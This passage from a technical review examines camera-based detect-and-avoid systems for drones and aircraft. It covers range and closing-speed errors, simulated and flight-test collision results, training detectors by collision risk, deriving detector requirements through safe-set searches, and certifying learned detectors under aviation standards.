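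Ghosh and colleagues report that the 2020 edition of ASTM F3442 requires range estimates within 15% of the truth and a 95% probability of tracking the intruder. With a one-pixel error, a box must be about 8 pixels wide to meet the 15% limit, and the Cessna's box is that wide at roughly 760 metres. The range formula also requires the correct wingspan. A Boeing 737-800 spans about 36 metres, so at 3.3 km it is as wide in the image as a Cessna at 1 km, and a detector with a single "aircraft" class does not distinguish between them.

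AirTrack estimates distance with a network trained on images with known ranges. Its median error stayed within 15% out to 1.5 km, on images nearly four times as wide as the 640 pixels assumed here. Applying the limit to the median is lenient, because half of the estimates have larger errors.

Closing speed is harder still. At 100 metres per second, the Cessna's range falls from 1,000 to 900 metres in one second, and its width grows from 6.1 to 6.8 pixels. That growth is smaller than a one-pixel error. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the need for a wingspan by calculating the time to closest approach from the growth of the box:

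time to closest approach = (t₂ − t₁) / (√(a₂/a₁) − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the areas of the box at times t₁ and t₂. If the box keeps its shape, the square root is simply the ratio of the widths, and the exact widths give 9 seconds. If the second box is one pixel too wide, the result is 3.6 seconds. If it is one pixel too narrow, the result is negative, as if the aircraft were flying away. Comparing images 3 seconds apart reduces the spread to between about 6 and 22 seconds, but uses up 3 seconds.

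The direction estimate is much more accurate. One pixel on this camera is about 0.1 degrees, or 2 metres to the side at a range of 1 km. But the predicted miss distance depends on how fast the direction changes, and in this example an error of one pixel per second in that rate shifts the prediction by 18 metres. An error in the ownship's measured attitude that changes by 0.1 degrees per second would have the same effect.

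A controller like ACAS X chooses advisories from a table, and one of the table's inputs is the estimated time to loss of horizontal separation. If the estimate is too long, the controller waits when it should act. If it is slightly too short, the controller alerts early. If it is far too short, the table can recommend no advisory because a collision seems unavoidable, even though there is still time to climb.

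Engineers at Amazon Prime Air have designed an avoidance rule to tolerate poor range estimates. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing an escape direction. One rule steers the drone directly away from the intruder's predicted position at closest approach. The other accounts for range errors, which shift the intruder's estimated position along the line of sight and distort its estimated velocity in the same direction. With these errors, the intruder's possible positions at closest approach lie near the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight, so the drone steers at right angles to that plane.

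Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters with and without each rule, using the drone's own tracking software and a statistical model of its detector. Without avoidance, 980 encounters ended in collision. That number fell to 81 when the drone steered away from the point and to 34 when it steered away from the plane. Hot-air balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions, and both rules almost always avoided them. Excluding balloon encounters, the risk ratios are 0.19 and 0.08. Both rules were tested with the same detector model, so the difference comes entirely from the avoidance rule.

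These ratios are for actual collisions, which Callari and colleagues define for most aircraft as entering a cylinder around the drone 7 metres in radius and 7 metres tall. They are not comparable with the Stanford NMAC rates. Which rule works better also depends on how much room the drone has to manoeuvre. When it could move only 15 metres vertically instead of 30, the risk ratio was 0.088 for steering away from the point and 0.127 for steering away from the plane. The plane rule did worse because it mostly chooses vertical escapes.

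### The AVOIDDS closed-loop test

Smyers and colleagues tested both detectors on their 8,640 simulated encounters, 30 for each of 288 sets of conditions. Every encounter was on course for an NMAC. In the table, the alert rate is the share of time steps with any advisory other than "clear of conflict".

| Encounters | Baseline NMAC rate | Baseline alert rate | Fair-weather NMAC rate | Fair-weather alert rate |
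|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.143 | 0.187 | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| Clear | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.188 | 0.186 |
| High cirrus | 0.134 | 0.192 | 0.153 | 0.206 |
| Scattered | 0.142 | 0.191 | 0.157 | 0.206 |
| Broken | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.156 | 0.194 |
| Overcast | 0.138 | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.183 |
| Stratus | 0.142 | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| Palo Alto | 0.144 | 0.199 | 0.160 | 0.203 |
| Boston | 0.147 | 0.185 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
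| Oshkosh | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Reno | 0.141 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| King Air C90 | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.141 | 0.280 | 0.152 | 0.287 |
| 08:00 to 10:00 | 0.140 | 0.186 | 0.178 | 0.193 |
| 10:00 to 13:00 | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | 0.144 | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.194 |
| 15:00 to 17:00 | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.181 | 0.182 |

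The baseline had about 1,240 NMACs and the fair-weather model about 1,430. The difference is about four standard errors, so random variation in the choice of encounters is unlikely to explain it.

Smyers and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mAP tended to have fewer NMACs. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between mAP and NMAC rate across the 17 groups is −0.80 for the fair-weather model but only −0.35 for the baseline. The baseline's NMAC rates vary little, and much of the variation could be chance, since the rate for each cloud group of 1,440 encounters has a standard error of about 0.009. The baseline performed far worse on test images with stratus than on those with any other cloud type, but its NMAC rate in stratus is average.

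Smyers and colleagues point out the Boeing 737 as an exception: it was the easiest aircraft to detect, but the baseline had more NMACs with it than with the King Air. This ranking is weak evidence, because the gap of 0.009 is only about one standard error, and the 737 had the lowest NMAC rate of the three aircraft with the fair-weather model.

Surprisingly, 14% of the 737 encounters ended in an NMAC, even though the baseline found 98.8% of the 737s in the test images and the controller issued advisories against them more than twice as often as against Cessnas. Missed detections probably account for only some of these NMACs. In others, the intruder may have been outside the camera's view, which would happen at about a quarter of the tested headings if the camera has a 60-degree field of view. The controller may also have failed in some encounters where detection worked. Smyers and colleagues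 do not report a run with a perfect detector, which would show how many NMACs remain without detection errors.

The interrogation step limits the test further because a badly sized box has the same effect as a perfect one, and range errors, speed errors and identity switches cannot cause an NMAC. The test also leaves out non-cooperative aircraft, and an ownship with an interrogator could find cooperative aircraft without a camera. Smyers and colleagues suggest that future controllers should account for uncertainty in the intruder's state.

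### ViSafe in simulation and flight

ViSafe, the drone system of Kapoor and colleagues, does not interrogate transponders. It carried an ADS-B receiver but did not use it, so all its information about the intruder came from its cameras.

AirTrack first aligns two successive images to cancel the camera's motion. It then finds possible aircraft, estimates their distance and passes the candidates to a small second network that rejects false detections. For each intruder, ViSafe runs two Kalman filters, one for direction and one for range. Kapoor and colleagues tried a single filter, but noisy range measurements degraded the direction estimates. The detector runs 8 times a second and the filters update the controller 24 times a second, so the controller often works from the filters' predictions.

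The controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that scores how close the situation is to being unsafe:

h = c + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k · ḋ

Here d is the distance between the aircraft, ḋ is its rate of change, D is the minimum allowed distance, and c, n and k are constants that the designers tune. A positive h is unsafe. The value of h rises as the aircraft get closer and is higher when they are closing fast, because ḋ is then negative. At each step, the controller makes the smallest change to the drone's planned speed and turn rate that limits how fast h can rise towards zero or, if h is already positive, lowers it. All manoeuvres are horizontal.

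With perfect information, this method mathematically guarantees separation. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the detector misses the intruder. Range errors also weaken it, because d and ḋ both come from the camera's range estimate.

The table gives the flight results. Its last column uses the number of flights that came too close, because the paper's NMAC probabilities for two of the tests do not match those counts.

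| Flight test | Closing speed | Average closest distance, without and with ViSafe | Flights too close with ViSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, six-rotor drone | 20 m/s | 41 m, 52 m | 2 of 4 |
| Overtaking | 5 m/s | 44 m, 56 m | 1 of 4 |
| Crossing | 11 m/s | 47 m, 72 m | 1 of 4 |
| Head-on, fixed-wing drone | 40 m/s | 31 m, 46 m | 0 of 2 |
| Head-on, second site | 20 m/s | 27 m, 39 m | 0 of 3 |

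All 17 comparison flights without ViSafe came too close, compared with 4 of 17 with it. The headline result is from the fastest test, at a closing speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h). Both flights succeeded, but such a small sample is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. The closing speed was also less than half of that in the Stanford encounters, and the intruders were drones. The average closest distances with ViSafe, 39 to 72 metres, are all inside the 152-metre horizontal limit that Smyers and colleagues use for an NMAC, so avoiding one by their definition would have required enough vertical separation.

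For a larger test, Kapoor and colleagues built a digital copy of the test site, rendered 12,000 encounters in 10 combinations of weather and light, and sent the images to the same computer that flies on the drone. With ViSafe, the aircraft came too close in 6,071 encounters, or 51%. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the simulation gives a reliable and somewhat pessimistic estimate of performance in flight. That may be right, but 17 flights are too few to confirm it, and the simulations included weather that the flights may not have had.

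About nine tenths of the simulated failures occurred with the intruder below the horizon, where ViSafe's failure rate was 91%. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the system cannot hold a consistent track when the background changes quickly. Ghosh and colleagues measured AirTrack's recall on single images at 0.59 above the horizon and 0.36 below it. The two studies used different images, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a moderate drop in recall seems to have accompanied an almost complete loss of protection, which a requirement on recall alone would not have predicted.

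### The dispute over false alarms

Corso and colleagues write that false positives reduce efficiency but "do not affect the risk of a collision". This is a reasonable assumption for their simulation, because each encounter has one intruder, which is on course for an NMAC, and there is nothing else to hit. A false box might even help if the simulator accepts any box as a detection, because it would trigger an interrogation and give the controller the real intruder's state.

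Under the assumption that false alarms carry no risk, the safest detector has a confidence threshold near zero. Corso and colleagues recognise that a bias towards reporting aircraft could improve safety in this way while reducing efficiency.

In real airspace, an unnecessary manoeuvre can be dangerous. Callari and colleagues found this for real intruders. Of their 10,000 encounters, 9,020 would have ended without a collision if the drone had done nothing. Steering away from the predicted point caused collisions in 48 of these, more than half of the 81 collisions that remained under that rule. Steering away from the plane caused collisions in 9.

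Each rule prevented about 950 collisions, far more than it caused. But in nearly a tenth of these encounters, the aircraft were already on a collision course. In traffic where that share is smaller, the balance would be less favourable, at least among encounters close enough to trigger a manoeuvre.

A false alarm can also interfere with the response to a real aircraft. When there are two intruders, ACAS X scores each manoeuvre by its worst result against either of them. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the intruders are at equal distances on opposite sides, so turning left and turning right are equally bad and the system chooses no manoeuvre. If one of those intruders were a false detection, the ownship would not turn away from the real one. At low altitude, avoiding a false detection may also take the ownship towards an obstacle or another drone's route. Callari and colleagues keep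 their drone within 30 metres of its planned path for this reason.

Kapoor and colleagues found that false positives often upset ViSafe's controller, and they relied on filtering to keep them out. Filtering can also remove real aircraft. AirTrack's second network cut false boxes from 0.011 to 0.002 per image, but recall fell from 0.478 to 0.463. That seems worthwhile, but at 10 images per second it still leaves about 65 false boxes an hour. A tracker can discard those that appear only once. Tracking is less useful against a fixed object such as the tip of a mast, which stays in view and grows as the drone approaches, much as an aircraft would. Callari and colleagues expect such mistakes. When an intruder seems almost stationary and on course to hit the drone, their plane rule steers sideways by default, because the intruder may be a cell tower.

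On crewed aircraft, false alarms also affect whether pilots follow the system's advisories. Katz and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. TCAS has produced many such alerts in busy airspace, often about real aircraft that posed no danger, and one aim of ACAS X was to reduce them. Even when a drone manoeuvres automatically, its operator could respond to frequent false alarms by raising the threshold or switching the system off.

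The case against the 2022 assumption is persuasive, but none of these studies measured how many collisions false detections cause. The Stanford simulator could be adapted to measure this. It would need encounters that end safely without a manoeuvre, flights with no intruder, flights with more than one, and a controller that estimates the state of whatever the detector boxes. Testers could then run each flight with and without the false boxes and compare the NMAC counts.

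## Training and specifying a detector by collision risk

Recall and mAP ignore how much each miss matters. Two Stanford methods instead start from collision risk. Corso and colleagues use the risk of each miss to decide how to train the detector. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) work out how well a detector must perform to keep the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) below a chosen limit.

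### The risk of a single miss

Corso and colleagues calculate the risk of a miss with a Markov decision process, the kind of model they also use to compute their controller. Such a model consists of states, actions, costs, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For the controller, the actions are climbs and descents. For the risk calculation, the controller stays fixed and the action is the detector's error ε, which is 0 if the detector finds the intruder and 1 if it misses. The controller then responds to the detector's output, the aircraft move for one second, and the detector gets another image.

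The cost applies at the end of the encounter, when the time to loss of horizontal separation reaches zero. It equals 150 minus the difference in altitude in metres, so it is 150 for two aircraft at the same altitude and zero for two aircraft 150 metres apart in altitude.

The risk of a miss also depends on how likely the detector is to find the aircraft in later images. To estimate this, Corso and colleagues ran the baseline detector on 10,000 images across the range of states, then fitted a small network to predict the probability of detection from altitude difference and time remaining. They use these probabilities to work backwards from time zero, as the designers of ACAS X do, but they keep the whole distribution of final costs, not just the average. This calculation takes under 10 seconds on a desktop processor.

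The risk of error ε in state s is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the future cost:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR_α (future cost after error ε in state s)

CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, and α sets how many to include. At α = 0 it is the average of all outcomes, and at α = 0.8 it is the average of the worst fifth. Suppose a state has ten equally likely final costs: seven zeros, 50, 100 and 150. The plain average is 30, but the CVaR at α = 0.8 is 125.

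A higher α makes the estimate more cautious, which helps if the new detector's errors differ from the assumed ones, but too much caution can hurt performance. In Corso and colleagues' first test, a controller balanced a simulated pendulum using camera images, and performance fell when α was too high. They suggest that if every later error is assumed to be the worst possible, the pendulum will fall whatever the network outputs now, so training does not reward accuracy. The equivalent for aircraft is assuming that the detector will miss the intruder in every later image.

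### Risk in the loss and in the training data

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training images. Corso and colleagues add the risk to the ordinary loss L:

risk-weighted loss = L + λ · ρ(s, ε)

The constant λ sets how much the risk counts. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's output, but a detection either passes the confidence threshold or does not. They therefore use YOLOv5's objectness score p to blend the two risks:

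ρ(s, p) = p · ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p) · ρ(s, 1)

Suppose the risk is 20 if the detector finds the intruder and 120 if it misses. At a score of 0.4, the blended risk is 80, and raising the score by 0.1 lowers it by 10. If a collision is almost unavoidable, the two risks might be 140 and 142, and the same rise in the score lowers the blended risk by only 0.2. Training therefore puts the most weight on raising the scores of aircraft whose detection would change the outcome.

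The second technique changes the training images. Each state gets a weight equal to the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error:

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

where the maximum runs over all possible errors. For the detector, the worst error is a miss, so the weights in the two examples are 100 and 2. A program draws states at random, keeps each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and renders an image for each state that it keeps.

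The weight is low when the intruder is far away, because the detector will have more chances to find it. It is also low in the last seconds before a collision at equal altitude, when the risk is very high and detection barely reduces it. The weight is highest in between, when there is just enough time to avoid a collision.

### The same recall with a third fewer NMACs

Corso and colleagues trained YOLOv5s with neither technique, with each one alone, and with both. They trained each of these four variants three times and tested it on 1,000 simulated encounters. They measured precision and recall on a separate set of 1,000 images, with the intruders placed uniformly across the field of view.

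| Training | NMACs compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Risk-weighted loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Risk-driven data | 33% fewer | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |

NMACs fell by a third or more while recall barely changed, so a developer who compared these detectors by recall would have seen no reason to prefer any of them.

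Average recall can barely change even when a detector improves substantially in the states where detection matters. Suppose that 5% of the test images show such states, and that recall in those images rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If recall on the other 95% stays at 0.37, average recall rises only from 0.38 to 0.39. The detector now misses half as many of the aircraft that matter, but the change in the average is smaller than the variation between training runs. These shares are invented, but a test set with uniformly placed intruders will contain few images from the short period when detection matters most.

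The effect of a given recall also depends on what the system does after a detection. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) reports a method that recognised 185 of the 482 video frames in which a collision was less than a second away, also a recall of 0.38. The paper argues that later misses would not matter, because a real robot would start its evasive manoeuvre at the first detection. The Stanford controller does not commit to a manoeuvre at the first detection, so a later miss can interrupt the climb.

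The 33% and 37% figures have some weaknesses. Corso and colleagues use the steady precision to rule out the possibility that the new detectors simply report aircraft more readily, and it does count against a general rise in false boxes. But precision was measured on the same uniform images as recall, so it could hide extra false boxes in the views that the new training favours, and it doesn't cover images with no intruder.

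Some of the 33% gain from risk-driven data may come from a closer match between training and test images rather than from the risk weights. The baseline's training images show intruders flying in any direction. To turn a risky state into an image, Corso and colleagues draw speeds and relative headings from the same ranges as in the test encounters, so the intruders mostly fly towards the camera, as they do in the tests. Training another detector on images with the same speeds and headings but no risk weights would separate the two effects.

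The benefit of risk weighting is clearer in the pendulum results. With only 50 training examples, a network trained on uniformly drawn states kept the pendulum upright for an average of 152 out of 500 time steps. A network trained on risk-weighted states, with the best setting of α, kept it upright for all 500 steps in all five runs. In a separate test with 10,000 examples, the risk-weighted loss raised the average from 234 steps to 492.

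The risk-weighted loss helped the pendulum network far more than the aircraft detector, perhaps because the direction of the pendulum network's errors affects how dangerous they are. If the pendulum leans slightly, overestimating the lean still produces a push in the right direction, while estimating that it is upright produces no push. The loss trains the network to favour overestimates. The aircraft detector can only detect an aircraft or miss it, so the loss can only raise its scores.

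Three runs per variant are also too few to tell whether 37% is really better than 33%, and all the images are simulated. Corso and colleagues say that their methods give no safety guarantee and that a detector trained this way still needs separate validation.

The risk function also does not fit a system with a tracker, because the risk of a miss then depends on how many misses came before it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses. The first miss adds almost no risk, but five more misses after the ninth lead to a crash. A developer could extend the method by adding the number of consecutive misses to the state, though this would make the table larger.

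The weights also depend on the controller. If its designers add turns or allow a faster climb, detection will matter most at a different moment. The developer will then have to recalculate the weights and perhaps retrain the detector.

### Later work on training by consequences

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) later applied this idea to cars in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the simplified error model with the detector itself, running in a driving simulator. The detector finds objects, a controller accelerates or brakes, and four rules penalise collisions, too little clearance, unnecessary braking and slow progress. If a wrong box leads to a violation, training substitutes the correct box and weights it by the size of the violation. This resembles Corso and colleagues' weighting of risky states, but the weights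 come from what happened in the simulator.

The table compares three ways of fine-tuning the same detector. "Vehicles ahead" are those in the car's own lane and travelling in the same direction, which are the ones the rules take into account.

| Fine-tuning reward | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Accuracy on vehicles ahead, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
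| Correct boxes only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Safety rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Training on the safety rules alone made the detector much better at finding the objects that mattered, but worse at finding the rest. The difference was largest in fog, which was absent from the fine-tuning data for all the detectors. The rules also cover false alarms, which Corso and colleagues' risk function omits. In clear weather, the detector trained on correct boxes scored 1.98 for unnecessary braking, and the other two scored zero.

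These results are preliminary. Fan and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs, and their totals add squared impact speeds to clearance shortfalls in metres, so the totals do not translate into a collision probability. Their method also needs the simulator to run throughout training, whereas Corso and colleagues compute the risk once, before training.

A hit-or-miss error model leaves out misplaced boxes, which can also be dangerous. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a box that places a truck too far away and leaves part of it uncovered. It proposes a loss that penalises such errors more than harmless ones, which cut the collision rate of a driving system by nearly 30%. In a camera-based DAA system, the corresponding error would be a box that is too narrow, which makes the intruder seem farther away than it is.

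Risk can also be used to decide where the detector should look. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a driving system that places hypothetical objects in the scene, checks how the planner would respond to them, and uses the results to direct a YOLOv8s detector to parts of the image. On 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, this system had the fewest needless hard-braking events and missed the fewest situations that required braking of all the detection methods compared. According to the paper, the experiment describes braking behaviour and does not establish driving safety. An aircraft that searches its camera image in tiles could choose tiles in a similar way, but it would still need to search the rest of the sky often enough to notice new traffic.

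### From a collision limit to a detector requirement

A developer who improves a detector's training still needs to know when the detector is good enough. To determine this, Katz and colleagues describe a detector by three numbers and simulate encounters to find which combinations keep the NMAC probability below a limit. Those combinations form the safe set. The simulator randomly sets whether the detector finds the intruder at each time step, so it does not need a trained network or images.

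Two of the numbers define a detection curve, which gives the probability of detection at range r:

P(r) = y₀ · (1 − r/x₀) for r between 200 and 1,000 metres, and 0 at any other range

The line starts at y₀ at zero range and would reach zero at x₀. The third number is the camera's horizontal field of view.

Katz and colleagues based this shape on the baseline and risk-driven detectors of Corso and colleagues. They measured how often each detector found intruders at different ranges and placed the line at or below the measured values. They simulated 200 encounters using both the real networks and the lines. The lines produced more NMACs, as intended, but showed the same safety trends. Recall by range therefore seems to capture a difference between the detectors that average recall misses.

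The next table applies four such curves to the head-on example from the previous section, where the detector gets useful images at 900, 800 and 700 metres. The last two columns give the probability that it misses the intruder in all three images, first if the misses are independent and then if one lasting cause, such as haze, determines all three results.

| x₀ | y₀ | P at 900 m | P at 800 m | P at 700 m | All missed, independent | All missed, lasting cause |
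|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 59% | 76% |
| 1,500 m | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 15% | 47% |
| 3,000 m | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 7% | 39% |
| 3,000 m | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 8% |

At 200 metres, the third detector has a detection probability of 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the second. It still detects more intruders in time because its performance falls more slowly with range. A safe set can include either design if the simulated encounters turn out well enough.

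Conventional requirements set a separate threshold for each measure of performance. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), an example written around the aviation software standard DO-178C, requires the system to detect cooperative traffic at 20 nautical miles or more, within the same angles as in DO-387, and at an average rate of at least once per second. Such requirements are easy to check, but they do not allow strength in one respect to make up for weakness in another. An average rate also permits long gaps between detections if the system detects traffic more often at other times.

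### Searching for the safe set

Katz and colleagues tested 21 values of x₀ from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, 21 values of y₀ from 0.8 to 1.2, and 8 fields of view from 30 to 100 degrees. They ran 10,000 encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations, about 35 million in total, as a reference for judging faster methods.

Their own method, smoothing bandits, is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Here, each combination is a machine and each simulated encounter is one pull. The method keeps a probability distribution for each combination's NMAC rate and accepts the combination as safe when the rate has at least a 95% probability of being below the limit. With a limit of 0.3, a combination with 20 NMACs in 100 encounters qualifies, but one with 25 does not, because the probability that its true rate is above 0.3 is still more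 than 5%.

The smoothing part lets similar combinations share results. For example, if a detector with an x₀ of 2,000 metres avoids ten NMACs, the method might count that as six successes for a detector with an x₀ of 2,100 metres. The amount of sharing depends on a length parameter, which the method learns separately for each combination. Where the NMAC rate changes quickly from one combination to the next, the results support less sharing.

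After each encounter, the method picks the next combination to simulate. It favours combinations that are likely to be safe or have few results so far, and it stops testing a combination once that combination is accepted. This avoids most of the simulations that a full grid would use on combinations whose status is already clear.

Katz and colleagues compared smoothing bandits with two older methods. Like smoothing bandits, a Gaussian process shares results between neighbouring combinations, but it needs a fixed batch of encounters at each one. Batches of 100 gave results so noisy that it left out many safe combinations, and batches of 5,000 were slow. An ordinary bandit method can run one encounter at a time but does not share results between neighbours. Smoothing bandits were the most efficient on both the pendulum and the aircraft problem. On the pendulum, they found most of the safe set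 in 500 simulations, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid.

### How far to trust a safe set

Katz and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 without justifying it, so it is best read as an illustration. Every encounter ends in an NMAC without avoidance, so with a detector at the limit, 30% still do. By comparison, the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues cites estimates that TCAS cuts mid-air collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it. An actual requirement would need a limit that the authority accepts.

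A stricter limit also needs more simulation. Without using results from neighbouring combinations, eight encounters with no NMAC are enough to accept a combination at a limit of 0.3, but a limit of 0.01 requires 298. Under the 95% rule, up to about one in 20 accepted combinations could be unsafe. These are likely to lie near the edge of the safe set, so a developer should aim for a detector well inside it.

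The encounter model limits what the safe set can show about field of view. Katz and colleagues use the encounters of Corso and colleagues, in which an intruder on an exact collision course is never more than about 33 degrees off the nose. Widening the camera's field of view beyond about 80 degrees therefore has almost no benefit in these simulations, although DO-387 requires 220 degrees. The same method with crossing and overtaking traffic would produce a different safe set.

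The three numbers also depend on each other in a real camera. If detection depends on an aircraft's width in pixels, widening the view from 60 to 100 degrees with the same image size roughly halves the range at which the detector works, so an x₀ of 2,000 metres would fall to about 970 metres. Some combinations in a safe set may therefore be impossible to achieve with one camera.

The detection curve averages over every condition except range, so a line below it may still overstate the detector's performance against terrain, in haze, or on a small white glider. ViSafe did far worse with intruders below the horizon than above it, so a single curve would not describe either case accurately. A developer could fit separate curves for the main conditions and require all of them to lie in the safe set. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a more detailed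 model, in which the probability of detection depends on the object's three-dimensional position relative to the robot.

Even an accurate curve gives the wrong answer if misses persist from one image to the next. In the earlier table, the second and third detectors have failure rates below 0.3 if misses are independent and above 0.3 if they have a lasting cause, so the same curves could put these detectors inside or outside the safe set. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robot navigation, avoids this problem by bounding the probability that the robot misses an obstacle at any time during a run. For aircraft, this approach would require the detector to find the intruder in time in a minimum share of encounters.

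### Requirements that depend on the tracker

A tracker can change how good the detector needs to be. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds on the method of Katz and colleagues to study this in a system that looks for vehicles on a runway before an aircraft lands. The system's detector draws boxes with confidence scores, and its tracker uses the scores to estimate the probability that each object exists. The study used a camera-equipped Boeing aircraft and a Boeing data set of landings.

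Their requirement concerns the detector's calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence scores and the share of its boxes that are correct. They split the possible errors into bands l and require

Σ P(failure | l) · P(l) < α

where P(l) is the share of tracks with a calibration error in band l, P(failure | l) is the system's failure rate for those tracks, and α here is the highest acceptable failure rate overall. A failure means that the tracker's estimate is wrong by more than 0.4. The developer measures P(failure | l) for a given tracker, and the formula then limits how often the detector may be badly calibrated.

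Deglurkar and colleagues compared three trackers that use the confidence scores. One uses each score as given, and the other two use the mean and variance of recent scores. Failures became more common as calibration error grew, and the increase was sharpest for the tracker that uses scores as given.

In an invented example, every tracker fails on 5% of well-calibrated tracks, and the overall failure rate must not exceed 10%. If the simplest tracker fails on 50% of badly calibrated tracks, at most 11% of tracks may be badly calibrated. If a better tracker fails on only 20% of them, up to 33% of tracks may be badly calibrated. Whether a detector meets its requirement can therefore depend on which tracker it is used with.

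The measured rates come from only 12 landing scenarios, and Deglurkar and colleagues call the resulting requirement approximate. In a second analysis, they brighten or darken the landing images and look for the range of changes over which the system's average errors stay below a limit. Like Katz and colleagues, they search for a safe set, but their set consists of lighting changes, and they run the actual detector on images instead of assuming a detection curve.

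## What certification asks of a learned detector

A developer whose detector meets its collision-risk requirement in simulation still has to give a certification authority evidence that the detector works and that the search for mistakes was thorough enough, given the consequences of a failure. For conventional avionics, ARP4754 describes how to produce that evidence for systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. All three standards assume that people design the equipment and can explain its parts.

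### Systems, software and hardware

Under ARP4754, the developer first classifies the effect of each possible failure, then writes requirements for the whole system, divides the functions among hardware and software items, and gives each item a development assurance level (DAL). *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) argues that a neural network causes no special difficulty at this stage, because the standard treats each item as a black box. The paper used revision A. Revision B has since replaced it, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations on how to apply the standard.

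A camera's DAL depends on how it is used. If it points out traffic to a pilot who is also looking outside, a failure might have only minor effects, which would make it DAL D. If it is a drone's only protection against gliders, a failure could lead to a mid-air collision, and the safety assessment would probably require a higher level.

DO-178C divides software requirements into two levels. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Developers must link the code to the low-level requirements, and the low-level requirements to the high-level ones.

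DO-254 matters because detectors often run on graphics processors. It has no specific objectives for off-the-shelf graphics processors, and Dmitriev and colleagues note that EASA's additional guidance covers them only for cockpit displays. They propose treating a graphics processor like an ordinary processor, whose assurance comes mainly from the software it runs, though its many cores remain a separate certification challenge. If the developer builds the network into a programmable chip instead, the difficulties with tracing and coverage also apply to the code that describes the chip.

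### Where the network does not fit

Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. A network is a long formula made of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write code from it. The high-level requirements are still written in ordinary text. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already allows an engineer's model to serve as low-level requirements.

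The developer cannot trace a learned detector's weights to the high-level requirements, and reviewers cannot read millions of weights and judge whether they are accurate and consistent. Testing the network on a data set can replace part of that review, but someone still has to check that the data set is correct and complete.

DO-178C requires two kinds of test coverage. The developer must show that the tests cover every requirement, which is impossible when the requirements are weights that nobody can interpret. The tests must also exercise the structure of the code, but this reveals little about a network. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input exercised all of the code.

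The developer could instead treat the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows software to load from a separate file, but would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. This is practical for a short list of settings, but not for the 7.2 million parameters of the Corso network.

None of these problems prevents approval at DAL D, because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. In Dmitriev and colleagues' tables, only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply, and they set aside two of those as irrelevant to their design. They conclude that a developer can meet every applicable objective with existing methods. That seems right, although the network is no better understood at DAL D. An authority accepts less knowledge of the design at this level because a failure would do little harm.

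Developers often start with the parameters of a network already trained on ordinary photographs, as Chigot and colleagues did for their runway detector. Developers may not know who labelled those photographs, or whether some of them also appear in the test set. If the other training images are all simulated, these photographs may be the only real images the network learns from, so the pretrained parameters are valuable as well as hard to document. Starting from random parameters avoids this documentation problem but may reduce performance on real images.

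Open-source training code has an uncertain development history because its programmers did not follow DO-178C. The code does not run on the aircraft, so its errors matter only if they affect the trained network, where testing may reveal them. The developer still has to record the exact version and settings so that someone else can repeat the training.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) apply these standards to a YOLO detector. Their system uses a forward-facing camera to find airport signs and identify their type. They define three variants.

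| Variant | What it does | DAL |
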